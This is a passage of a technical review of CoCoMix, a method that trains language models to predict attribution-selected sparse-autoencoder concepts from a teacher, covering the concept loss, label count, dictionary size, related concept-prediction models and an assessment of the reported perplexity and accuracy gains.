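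Their evidence that the output score matters comes from steering a model's text by amplifying latents. On a steering benchmark with the instruction-tuned 9B model, they report that discarding latents with low output scores gave a two- to threefold improvement over other researchers' published results for SAE steering. In their own runs, selection alone produced smaller gains. The best filter raised the benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 86 percent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 21 percent).

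Other steering research also supports selecting latents by their effects. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* ranks latents by how much amplifying them changes the next-token distribution, and reports 52.5 percent better steering than with the output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. Both papers study models that are already trained, and a latent that steers text well isn't necessarily a good training target.

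### An audit with multiple-choice questions

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that predict a model's mistakes also influence its answers. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, two finished models (Gemma 3 1B and 4B) and autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. From 81,304 candidates, they kept latents that helped to predict wrong or uncertain answers and discarded those that mostly tracked the format, such as the letter of the correct option or the wording of the prompt. They then applied direct logit attribution, which left 55 latents. This measure multiplies a latent's activation by how far its decoder direction favours the correct answer over the strongest wrong one. Unlike a gradient, it ignores what later layers do to the signal.

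They set each of these latents to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations, and recorded the change in the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. They made the same changes to randomly chosen active latents.

| Measure | Selected latents | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in margin, edits to the question or options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
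| Wrong answers corrected, edits to the question or options | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Average change in margin, edits to the last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected latents had somewhat more influence than random ones for edits to the question or the options. However, random edits tended to be larger, and after adjusting for size and context, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a clear difference in margin only for the options. Corrections were rare in both groups. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, the selected latents had less influence than the random ones. This is the least encouraging result for CoCoMix's method, which computes its scores at the equivalent position.

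The filter against format may partly explain this result. The audit compared its latents with those chosen by HalluSAE, an existing method that also uses direct logit attribution but has no such filter. HalluSAE's latents changed the margin at the last token by 1.76 on average, more than ten times as much as the filtered latents, but did not correct significantly more errors. They were active in 58 percent of cases, compared with about 0.13 percent for the filtered latents, and 95.5 percent of them failed the test for format in every setting where HalluSAE used them. Attribution can therefore find latents with a large effect on the next token, but in this setting they were mostly common latents tied to the format of the question. If the same happens in ordinary text, many of CoCoMix's labels could represent punctuation or layout.

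### A core of 197 latents

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) come closest to using attribution to select something for training, but they selected latents to reuse in new autoencoders and trained no language model. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the hidden state on its own, which encourages its latents to represent general features. Martin-Linares and Ling trained theirs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with a full dictionary of about 65,000 latents.

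In each cycle, they computed the absolute value of activation times gradient for each latent on every sampled token. Each latent's score was a high quantile of these values, such as the 99th percentile. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total score as the core. They carried only the core's encoder directions into the next cycle and trained everything else from scratch. After seven cycles, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores.

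As a check, they trained one autoencoder with this core and another with a core of 197 random directions. During training, the second autoencoder almost stopped using its random core, while the first kept using the selected one. Attribution had therefore found directions useful for reconstruction as well as for predicting the next token.

The core is 0.3 percent of the dictionary, but most of the 65,000 latents were never considered for it, because the only candidates in each cycle were the existing core and the smallest nested dictionary. The core's size therefore doesn't show that 0.3 percent of the latents account for 90 percent of the effect. Scoring latents at the 99th percentile also penalizes rare ones, since a latent that fires on fewer than one token in a hundred scores zero, however large its effect when it fires. With roughly 320 of the 65,000 latents active per token, the average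 latent fires on about one token in two hundred, which is below that threshold.

CoCoMix ranks latents separately at each token, so a rare latent can still become a label where it matters. But the result suggests that attribution may repeatedly select the same few latents. If 197 latents supplied 90 percent of CoCoMix's labels, each would be a label at about one token in 55 on average, compared with one in 8,192 if all latents were used equally often. The student would then learn a few hundred common concepts well and get few examples of the rest. The actual concentration is unknown, but it could be measured by counting the labels.

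The selection also depended on the number of active latents. With 20 to 80 active per token, a range that includes CoCoMix's 32, few of the selected latents remained from one cycle to the next.

### Features that matter only for later tokens

Even a perfectly accurate score for the next token would miss features that the teacher computes at one position and uses only at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) studies how such features arise in models trained only to predict the next token. One cause, which the paper calls pre-caching, is that the loss at a later token also sends a gradient back through attention to earlier positions, which trains them to compute what later positions need. Another is that the same weights operate at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position can appear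 at others too.

One experiment measured the importance of pre-caching by training small models on children's stories with and without the gradients from later tokens. The average loss was 3.29 without them and 2.53 with them. Features such as parts of speech were equally easy to read from both models. However, the feature for a token's position in the full story did depend on pre-caching. The model had to infer this position because it saw only a 64-token excerpt. The experiment tested how a model learns its own features during training, without a teacher.

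Rofin and colleagues also examined SAE latents in a finished model, Gemma 2 2B. They set a latent to zero at a token where it was active, then divided the total change in the predictions at later positions by the change in the prediction of the next token. Latents related to code and other formal structure were more common at both extremes of this ratio. A latent with a very high ratio would rarely become a CoCoMix label, because it has little effect on the next token, the only one the score covers.

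Some of this information may still reach the labels later. If the teacher's first six layers carry it forward to the position where it matters, a latent there can represent it and receive a high score. Information that only the upper six layers carry forward never appears in a layer 6 latent at that position, so the labels would omit it. The student can still learn such features without the labels, since its next-token loss sends gradients back to earlier positions.

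The missed features are also not simply the ones that help predict later tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained linear predictors of tokens up to five places further on, and found that the predictors relied less on latents with a high ratio than on latents that mainly affect the next token. Next-token attribution may therefore capture a fair amount of information about upcoming tokens while missing intermediate results, such as the structure of a piece of code, that the model uses in computations at later positions.

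Attribution can measure a latent's effect on the loss for later tokens as well as the next one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which applies attribution to SAE latents in a finished model, defines a latent's effect on any number that can be computed from the model's output, and the loss on later tokens is such a number. CoCoMix's code may already include that loss if it processes whole passages at once. But the labels would be harder for the student to predict, because up to a thousand unseen tokens would influence each one.

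## How do the chosen concepts train the student, and how many should there be?

After the ranking, each token's labels are four index numbers. One might be 23843, the latent that Tack and colleagues describe as related to site addresses. The student learns to predict these numbers from its own hidden state, much as it learns to predict the next token.

### The concept loss

The prediction head gives each latent j a score z_j. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one across all C latents, and the concept loss is the average negative logarithm of the labels' probabilities:

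$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{K_{\text{attr}}}\sum_{i \in I} \log p_i$$

Here I is the set of labels at the token. With one label, this would be the ordinary next-token loss with latents in place of tokens.

With four labels, the loss can't reach zero, because four probabilities that sum to at most one can't all be close to one. The loss is lowest when the student gives each label a probability of a quarter, which leaves a loss of log 4, or 1.39. In general the minimum is log K_attr. An untrained student that spreads its probability evenly over 32,768 latents has a loss of log 32,768, or 10.4.

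To find the gradient, write the loss in terms of the scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \frac{1}{K_{\text{attr}}}\sum_{i \in I} z_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1/K_{\text{attr}} & \text{if } j \text{ is a label} \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At the start of training, each of the four labels has a gradient of almost exactly −0.25, so its score rises quickly. Every other latent has a gradient of about 0.00003, so its score falls very slightly. Updates raise a label's score until its probability reaches 0.25, and lower it if the probability goes above that. For example, if the student gives one label a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the loss is 1.82, and the next update lowers the first label's score, even though that label is correct, and raises the other three.

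In practice, attribution labels depend on the next token, so the same context doesn't always have the same four. Let r_i be the chance that latent i is one of the labels, given the text so far. The student's average loss is lowest when p_i = r_i / K_attr, and that lowest value is

$$\log K_{\text{attr}} - \frac{1}{K_{\text{attr}}} \sum_i r_i \log r_i$$

The second term is zero only if the labels are certain. Suppose two of the four labels are certain, and the other two are one pair of latents 80 percent of the time and a different pair 20 percent of the time. The minimum then rises from 1.39 to 1.64. The minimum on real text is unknown. Tack and colleagues report neither the concept loss their students reached nor the share of labels the students predicted correctly, so it is unclear how well the students learned to predict the labels.

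### What the labels leave out

The loss uses only which latents were chosen as labels, and ignores their estimated help and activations. In the earlier example with four latents, the estimated help was 0.9 for D, 0.8 for B, 0.3 for A and −0.6 for C. With two labels per token, D and B would each have a target probability of one half. The targets would be the same if D's estimated help were 9 instead of 0.9, or if B ranked above D.

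Latent A also helps the teacher, but it narrowly misses being selected as a label. Training therefore lowers its score by the same rule it applies to a latent unrelated to the text. With CoCoMix's actual settings, this happens to at least 28 of the 32 active latents at every token. The effect partly averages out over a long training run, because a latent that often becomes a label in similar contexts keeps a fairly high probability.

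Instead of equal targets, each latent could have a target q_i proportional to its estimated help, with negative values set to zero. D, B and A would then have targets of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the gradient would be p_j − q_j. This would take a few extra bytes of storage per token. Multiplying each token's loss by its total estimated help would also give less weight to tokens that were easy for the teacher, where all the scores are close to zero. Tack and colleagues don't report testing either variant.

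One argument for equal targets is that the attribution score is a rough estimate. Saturation can make it many times too small while leaving the order of the latents intact, so discarding the sizes removes some error along with the information. It would take an experiment to tell whether the error removed outweighs the information lost.

### One shared choice or 32,768 separate ones

The usual alternative for a task with several correct answers is a separate yes-or-no prediction for each latent. A sigmoid function σ turns each score into its own probability, and the loss is

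$$-\sum_{i \in I} \log \sigma(z_i) - \sum_{j \notin I} \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(z_j)\bigr)$$

This loss can reach zero, since the student can be certain of all four labels at once. Its weakness is that only 4 of the 32,768 latents are labels, so the correct answer for nearly every latent is "no". If every score starts at zero, each latent has a probability of one half and the loss is about 22,700. A student that gives every latent the same probability of 4 in 32,768 has a loss of only 40, even though it has learned nothing about the text. Early updates would mostly lower all the scores, unless the designer set the starting scores low or gave the four labels more weight.

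Competition for probability among correct labels, a common objection to the softmax, matters little in CoCoMix because every token has exactly four labels. The student's best estimate of a latent's chance of being a label is four times its softmax probability, so a softmax probability of 0.25 means certainty. The shared softmax would lose information if the number of labels varied. For example, if a latent became a label only when its attribution score passed a threshold, an easy token might have no labels and a difficult one ten. Separate predictions for each latent would suit that design.

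### Three cut-offs

CoCoMix selects the largest values from a long list at three different points, and two of the cut-offs happen to have the same value.

| Where the selection happens | What it ranks | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the teacher's autoencoder (K_SAE) | Pre-activations | 32 |
| In choosing the labels (K_attr) | Attribution scores | 4 |
| Between the student's prediction head and its later layers | The student's own concept scores | 32 |

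The student therefore trains on four labels but passes along 32 predicted concepts. It can't know which four labels apply, and keeping its 32 highest-scoring concepts leaves room for alternatives. In the ticket example, these could include both a website latent and a phone latent. The 32 concepts may differ from the 32 active in the teacher's autoencoder. A latent that is often active but seldom affects the next token will rarely be a label, so the student learns to give it a low score.

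CoCoMix passes on the scores rather than the probabilities. Adding 5 to all 32,768 scores changes neither the probabilities nor the concept loss, but it changes the vector that the later layers receive, so only the next-token loss determines the overall level of the scores. Scores also shrink slowly as probabilities fall. A latent that is a hundred times less likely than another scores only 4.6 lower, so if the top score is 12, the less likely latent enters the concept vector at 7.4, more than half the strength of the top one. The learned matrix that compresses the scores can adapt to this, but it can't easily separate a near-certain concept from a remote possibility.

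The next-token loss also appears to train the prediction head, through the 32 scores that the student passes on. Tack and colleagues describe the framework as end-to-end, which suggests that they don't block this gradient. If so, the scores both predict the teacher's labels and carry whatever information helps the later layers, even if it has little to do with the latent's original meaning. This could weaken the correspondence between a student's concept and the teacher's latent of the same number, though the steering examples suggest that it survives for some latents.

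### How much weight the concept loss gets

The total loss at each position is the next-token loss plus λ times the concept loss, and Tack and colleagues set λ to 0.1. An untrained student has a next-token loss of about 10.8 (the logarithm of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens), and the weighted concept loss adds 1.04. The initial gradient on each label's score is 0.025 after weighting, compared with almost 1 on the score of the correct next token.

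The distillation baseline uses a weight of 0.1, the same as the concept loss. Tack and colleagues say that this value consistently performed well for distillation, but they don't say so for the concept loss. According to Papernotes, the weight is meant to let the concept loss guide training without overwhelming next-token prediction.

The concept loss's weight, λ, matters most in the layers below the prediction head, where both losses train the same parameters. There, λ sets how far the student adapts its hidden states to the concept labels at the expense of next-token prediction. λ matters less for parameters that receive gradients only from the concept loss. CoCoMix trains with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so these parameters would learn at nearly the same speed whether λ was 0.1 or 1. A larger student may be able to reduce both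 losses more easily, so the best λ could depend on size, but CoCoMix uses 0.1 for all three students.

### Fewer labels or more

Tack and colleagues' preprint has no experiment on the number of labels. Papernotes gives the same value of four for the published version and lists no ablations (experiments that change or remove one component) of K_attr or λ. Any argument for a particular number is therefore an inference.

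More labels would describe more of the teacher's state. He et al. provide some indirect support for using more than the few largest latents. They compared autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token. Both reconstructed nearly the same share of variance, but the model generally predicted text better when it ran on the 160-latent reconstructions. Latents that add little to the reconstruction can apparently still matter to the predictions, at least as a group. Extra labels would also add almost no overhead, since the prediction head has the same size for any K_attr and 32 labels take 60 bytes instead of 8.

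However, more labels would dilute the signal. The loss is an average over the labels, so the total upward push on them is the same for any number of labels. Each of four labels has an initial gradient of −0.25, while each of 32 would have −0.03, and the most important latent would get the same weight as the thirty-second. A long enough list would also include harmful labels, because at most tokens some active latents make the actual next token less likely.

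With 32 labels, attribution could become irrelevant. If only active latents are eligible, as in Papernotes' formula, the top 32 by attribution are the same as the top 32 by activation. The ranking can matter only when the list is much shorter than the set of active latents. The comparison that favoured attribution used four labels, and attribution's advantage might shrink as K_attr grows. Under the preprint's formula, which also admits inactive latents, the two lists would still differ.

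A single label would give the clearest signal but the least reliable one, because any error that puts the wrong latent first would replace the whole target. With four labels, ranking errors within the top four have no effect, and an error at the boundary replaces one label in four. Four is therefore a plausible compromise, though the same reasoning would support three or eight. A useful experiment would train the smallest student with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 labels under both rankings, since the best number may depend on how the labels are chosen.

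### What a larger dictionary costs

The dictionary size C sets the number of possible labels and therefore the size of the prediction head. Tack and colleagues count (C + 32) × d extra active parameters, where d is the width of the student's hidden state. The prediction head accounts for C × d of these. The other 32 × d are in the 32 columns of the compression matrix that a token uses, one for each concept the student passes on. The following figures apply the same count to larger dictionaries.

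| Student | Width | C = 32,768 | Share of student | C = 131,072 | C = 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 512 | 16.8 million | 24% | 67.1 million | 8.2 billion |
| 386 million | 1,024 | 33.6 million | 9% | 134 million | 16.4 billion |
| 1.38 billion | 2,028 | 66.5 million | 5% | 266 million | 32.4 billion |

The width of 2,028 for the largest student is probably a misprint for 2,048, because 2,028 doesn't divide evenly among the model's 16 attention heads. With a width of 2,048, the figure for the original dictionary would be 67.2 million.

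This count leaves out most of the compression matrix, which has one column for every latent. In the smallest student, the matrix adds 16.8 million weights, and each token uses about 16,000 of them. The student therefore stores roughly 85 million weights, although its active count is 69 million.

Tack and colleagues compare models with equal active parameter counts, so a larger head leaves fewer parameters for the rest of the student. At the smallest size, the plain next-token model has a width of 624 and the CoCoMix student only 512. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would not fit in that student, because the head would take 67 of its 69 million parameters and the token embeddings take about 26 million. In the largest student, the head for the same dictionary would take about a fifth of the parameters.

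The larger head also takes more computation. By the same rough count as the earlier estimates, moving from 32,768 to 131,072 latents would raise training compute by about 60 percent for the smallest student, 16 percent for the middle one and 9 percent for the largest. Producing attribution labels would take about 0.8 billion operations per token instead of 0.5 billion.

A full head for a dictionary of 16 million latents would be more than 100 times as large as the smallest student, so a dictionary that size would need a different kind of head. Training examples would be less of a problem. With four labels per token and 20 billion tokens, each of the 16 million latents would be a label about 5,000 times if all were equally common, compared with 2.4 million times for each latent in the original dictionary. Real labels are unlikely to be spread that evenly. If a few thousand latents supply nearly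 all of them, as the research on attribution-selected cores suggests they might, a designer could count the labels first and build a head for only the most common latents. A head for 8,192 latents would have 4.2 million parameters in the smallest student, whatever the size of the full dictionary.

### What a larger dictionary offers

A larger dictionary represents the teacher's hidden state more accurately. Gao and colleagues found that, with K_SAE fixed, reconstruction error falls smoothly as the number of latents grows, approximately as a power law. They trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 and report that their measures of feature quality also generally improve with size. They released GPT-2 dictionaries with 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and CoCoMix uses the smaller one.

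A more accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee better labels. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, which the student then has to tell apart. Larger dictionaries also don't always reconstruct better. He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at the same sparsity. On the outputs of the attention layers, the larger autoencoders were less stable in preserving the model's predictions, and at layer 2 they also reconstructed relatively little of the variance. They suggest that the larger dictionary had broken stable features into less consistent pieces. He and colleagues don't report this problem for whole hidden states, which is where CoCoMix gets its latents.

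The student may not need all 32,768 concepts. In the 386-million-parameter student, Tack and colleagues found that 5.8 percent of the compression matrix's columns had a length below 0.01, so about 1,900 concepts contribute almost nothing to the concept vector. They infer that the student learned to ignore concepts that weren't useful, and they conjecture that ignoring them helps a large student learn from a weaker teacher.

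Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is unlikely to explain the short columns by itself. A column receives a gradient only when its concept is among the student's top 32, so a column that the student never selects just shrinks. Tack and colleagues used 20 billion training tokens for all experiments except their main comparison with next-token prediction. Over that many tokens, with the published settings, an unselected column would lose only about half its length, going from a typical starting length of about 0.6 to about 0.3, still far above 0.01.

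No published study appears to have trained students on SAE dictionaries of different sizes. The two GPT-2 dictionaries would make this comparison fairly easy, since the teacher and training recipe could stay the same. The larger students would test this better because the head would take up a smaller share of their budget.

### Vocabularies learned without an autoencoder

The closest experiments on vocabulary size come from ConceptLM, which has no teacher or SAE and builds its concepts from its own hidden states during pretraining. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. The Intern-NCP Team (2026) scaled the method to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*.

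Both models average the hidden states of four consecutive tokens into one vector. They then apply vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A single codebook for the whole vector would have to be huge, so the models split the vector into segments and quantize each segment with its own small codebook. ConceptLM uses one codebook per attention head, with 64 entries each. A model with 12 heads therefore has 768 entries in total but 64^12, or about 4.7 × 10^21, possible combinations. NCP-ArchPreview has 32 codebooks of 128 entries each.

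Liu and colleagues point out that their method allows more combinations than there are possible four-token strings, of which there are about 6 × 10^18 for a vocabulary of 50,000. This is less impressive than it sounds, because choosing four labels out of 32,768 already allows about 5 × 10^16 combinations for each token, and it isn't clear for either method how many combinations ever occur.

The practical advantage of segments is that they add few parameters. In NCP-ArchPreview, the codebooks and the heads that predict their entries have 17 million parameters. CoCoMix adds about as many to its smallest student, which is less than a hundredth the size of NCP-ArchPreview's model.

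The models predict the concept of the next four tokens from the concepts before it. Each segment has a prediction head that assigns a weight to every codebook entry, and the predicted segment is the weighted sum of the entries:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}^s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n^s\, \mathbf{e}_n^s, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_m \lVert \hat{\mathbf{c}}_m - \mathbf{c}_m \rVert_2^2$$

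Here N is the number of entries in a codebook, **e** an entry, M the number of four-token groups and **c** the averaged hidden state of a group. The target is the continuous vector **c**, not the nearest codebook entry. The codebook only restricts what the model can output, although both papers describe the concepts as discrete.

This makes the training signal quite different from CoCoMix's. When several continuations are possible, the average of their vectors minimises the expected squared error, even though it may not correspond to any of them. Cross-entropy over latents trains the student to give each alternative its own probability. The website and phone latents would be scored separately in CoCoMix, whereas a squared-error target would push the prediction towards a point between the two.

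The Intern-NCP Team say they predict through codebooks because plain regression would let the model output any vector, and the distance to the target alone doesn't define which vectors are valid concepts. A weighted sum of codebook entries keeps the output close to the states the codebook has learned, while still letting gradients flow through it. This restriction depends on the weights being positive and summing to one, which the team's softmax ensures. Liu and colleagues' formula shows no softmax, and without one, a codebook of 64 entries with 64 numbers each could produce any vector.

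| | CoCoMix | ConceptLM | NCP-ArchPreview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concepts | SAE on a finished teacher | The model's own hidden states | The model's own hidden states |
| Vocabulary | 32,768 latents | One codebook per attention head, 64 entries each | 32 codebooks, 128 entries each |
| Text covered by one target | One token position | Four tokens | Four tokens |
| Training target | Four labels | Continuous vector | Continuous vector |
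| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error |

Liu and colleagues varied the vocabulary size from 8 to 256 entries per codebook in a model with about 160 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks stayed between 40.0 and 40.4 percent. Average perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better) ranged from 63.0 to 70.4 with no clear trend. It was lowest at 16 entries, higher at 32 and highest at 256. Most of this variation came from one benchmark, LAMBADA Standard. On the web text in the comparison, perplexity ranged only from 12.62 to 12.70.

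Liu and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off between a small codebook, which is easier to predict, and a large one, which can hold finer detail. The results fit that interpretation but aren't convincing evidence for it, since random differences between training runs could produce the same pattern.

The number of codebooks had a slightly clearer effect. Accuracy rose from 39.5 percent with 2 codebooks to 40.7 with 24, then fell to 40.3 with 48. Shorter spans also helped a little, but they take more computation. Accuracy was 40.7 percent when each concept covered two tokens and 39.8 when each covered sixteen.

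These results are weak evidence about the best dictionary size for CoCoMix, because changing an SAE's dictionary would change the labels. Changing a codebook affects how the model represents its prediction, but the target is still the averaged hidden state.

In early experiments with learning the vocabulary during pretraining, Liu and colleagues found that the codebooks often collapsed, with most inputs mapped to a few entries. They solved this by passing the entries through a small two-layer network, after which the model used nearly all of them, even in a test with 12 codebooks of 1,024 entries. The codebooks also have to follow hidden states that change throughout training, so a separate codebook loss moves each entry towards the states assigned to it. Next-token training alone gave an average perplexity of 69.3. Adding the concept loss without the codebook loss worsened it to 76.3, while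 adding both improved it to 68.1.

Taking the target from the model's own states creates another risk, because the model could make those states easier to predict by making them less informative. The Intern-NCP Team blocks the gradient through the target, so the concept loss can't change the target directly. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't block this gradient. CoCoMix avoids the problem entirely because its teacher and autoencoder are fixed before the student's training begins.

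Because the dictionary is fixed, researchers can also look up what a latent responds to in the teacher, whereas a codebook entry is not trained to have a recognisable meaning. But a learned vocabulary is easier to adjust afterwards. When the Intern-NCP Team froze the rest of NCP-ArchPreview and trained only the 17 million parameters of the codebooks and their heads on mathematics, the model's average on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.6 to 34.8 percent. LoRA, a standard method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, reached 33.7 percent with the same number of trainable parameters. On a trivia benchmark, LoRA did better, raising the score from 40.3 to 57.8 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for the codebooks.

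## How much does the student gain, and does the choice of concepts explain it?

Tack and colleagues trained each of their three students in three ways: with next-token prediction alone, with distillation from GPT-2, and with CoCoMix. After 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText, CoCoMix had the lowest average perplexity and the highest average accuracy at every size.

| Student | Method | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
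|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | Next-token | 25.3 | 107.6 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 42.7% |
| | Distillation | 25.2 | 99.3 | 51.0 | 58.5 | 42.8% |
| | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 99.1 | 50.9 | 58.2 | 42.9% |
| 386 million | Next-token | 16.3 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 24.2 | 46.8% |
| | Distillation | 16.4 | 24.6 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 47.0% |
| | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 19.3 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | Next-token | 14.3 | 16.6 | 25.0 | 18.6 | 48.7% |
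| | Distillation | 14.2 | 16.6 | 24.9 | 18.5 | 49.1% |
| | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 15.4 | 24.9 | 18.1 | 49.7% |

LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word readers can guess only from the wider context, and WikiText-103 contains Wikipedia articles. The accuracy column gives the average over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science, on which random guessing would score about 37 percent.

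### Differences between single runs

LAMBADA accounts for about 80 percent of CoCoMix's advantage over next-token prediction in average perplexity for the smallest student, 85 percent for the middle one and 70 percent for the largest. The middle student looks like an outlier, since CoCoMix lowered its LAMBADA perplexity by 27 percent, compared with 8 percent for the smallest student and 7 percent for the largest. On WikiText, CoCoMix and distillation tied at the two larger sizes.

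The OpenWebText results are steadier. Compared with next-token prediction, CoCoMix lowered perplexity there by 2.4, 2.5 and 2.8 percent, or loss by 0.024, 0.025 and 0.028. Tack and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the noise has to be estimated from other research. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained 135-million-parameter students from several random starting points, and the gain from one change in its method varied by up to 0.008 between them. CoCoMix's gains on OpenWebText are about three times that, so they are probably real, although the two experiments used different data and training lengths.

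The accuracy gains are less certain. The usual public versions of the five tests contain about 17,500 questions, which gives each average a standard error of about half a percentage point. The error on a difference between two models is harder to estimate, because they answer the same questions. CoCoMix's gains over next-token prediction were 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points. In the largest student, three fifths of the gain came from WinoGrande, which has two options per question. The next-token model scored 50.0 percent on that test, no better than guessing.

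Still, the results generally favor CoCoMix. Across eight tests and three model sizes, it beat next-token prediction in 22 of 24 comparisons. It beat distillation in 18, tied in three and lost in three. There is therefore fairly good evidence that CoCoMix helps a student predict text, but only weak evidence that it improves reasoning, which was part of the motive for the method.

### Tokens saved and computation spent

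In a longer run of 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix student matched the next-token model's final OpenWebText perplexity using 21.5 percent fewer tokens.

A 21.5 percent saving in tokens can correspond to a small difference in quality, because perplexity falls slowly late in training. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained plain models on different amounts of educational web text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 11.2 with 100 billion tokens and 10.2 with 300 billion. On that curve, training on 21.5 percent fewer tokens raises perplexity by about 2 percent.

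The largest student reached the same perplexity with 21.5 percent fewer tokens, but it probably used around 30 percent more computation. The interleaved concept vectors raise its computation per token by an estimated 60 to 70 percent, and the token saving would offset an increase of only 27 percent. Producing the labels would add further computation.

At the largest model size, plain next-token training would probably do better than CoCoMix if both used the same amount of computation. The computation that CoCoMix used on 20 billion tokens could have trained a next-token model on about 33 billion. When Lu and Liu increased the training of their 1.7-billion-parameter model by a similar proportion, from 30 to 50 billion tokens, its perplexity fell by nearly 8 percent, compared with CoCoMix's gain of 2.8 percent. The two sets of models differ in data and context length, but the gap between these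 gains is wide.

The concept positions remain in the sequence when the trained student generates text, so each generated token also takes more computation. A transformer stores values for every earlier position in every layer, and based on the published dimensions, the largest CoCoMix student would store about 70 percent more of them than its baseline.

Saving tokens is more valuable when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer, so the 200-billion-token run must have made more than 20 passes over it. The saving in that run is therefore mostly fewer passes over the same text.

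Because of this repetition, part of the gain may come from reduced overfitting. A model can overfit text it trains on repeatedly, and an additional prediction task may reduce overfitting whatever the labels mean. Cai and colleagues trained a distilled student on the same 262 million tokens 16 times. Raising its weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered its loss by 0.033, slightly more than CoCoMix's largest gain on OpenWebText in the 20-billion-token comparison. Tack and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for every model. They also observe that CoCoMix's advantage grew during the 200-billion-token run, which would fit either reduced overfitting or useful concepts. A next-token baseline with tuned weight decay could help separate the two.

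### What a weaker teacher can add

Tack and colleagues regard CoCoMix's gains in the two students larger than GPT-2 as its main advantage over distillation. In the 386-million-parameter student, CoCoMix lowered average perplexity by 2.8, while distillation lowered it by 0.8. The researchers attribute the difference to CoCoMix's selective use of concepts.

Lu and Liu found, with a larger set of models, that distillation from a weak teacher can still help. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, and tried six weights for the distillation loss with each. In the comparisons below, the teacher has 0.7 billion parameters, and both teacher and student trained on 50 billion tokens. Positive numbers are improvements over plain training when distillation uses the best weight.

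| Student | Student size relative to teacher | Perplexity on the training distribution | Perplexity on other text | Accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.4 times | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8 billion | 5.4 times | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 billion | 11.4 times | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

The weak teacher worsened the student's fit to its training distribution but improved its predictions on other text. Distillation showed the same pattern in the 386-million-parameter CoCoMix experiment, with slightly worse perplexity on OpenWebText and better perplexity on LAMBADA and WikiText. CoCoMix improved perplexity on all three, including OpenWebText, where a weak teacher usually helps least. This favours CoCoMix, though the extra computation in the student's upper layers may account for some of the improvement.

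Distillation's weakness on the training distribution has a simple mathematical explanation. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token in some context, and q the teacher's. With a weight of 0.1 on the Kullback–Leibler term, the student's average loss is lowest when its own probabilities are

$$s = \frac{p + 0.1\,q}{1.1}$$

Distillation therefore trains the student toward a mixture of about 91 percent the true next-token distribution and 9 percent the teacher's, regardless of the student's size or training time. If the next word is "website" 80 percent of the time and "app" 20 percent, but the teacher predicts 40 and 60 percent, the best student under distillation gives "website" 76 percent. Its next-token loss is then 0.004 higher than the lowest possible. In the 386-million-parameter experiment, distillation's loss on OpenWebText was about 0.006 higher than plain training's.

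CoCoMix's concept loss has no such effect, because it applies to a separate prediction head. A student with enough capacity could minimise both losses at once. This would explain why a weak teacher does less harm in CoCoMix, even if its concepts were no better as training targets than its output probabilities. The concept loss can still take up capacity in the layers below the head, but a large student has more to spare.

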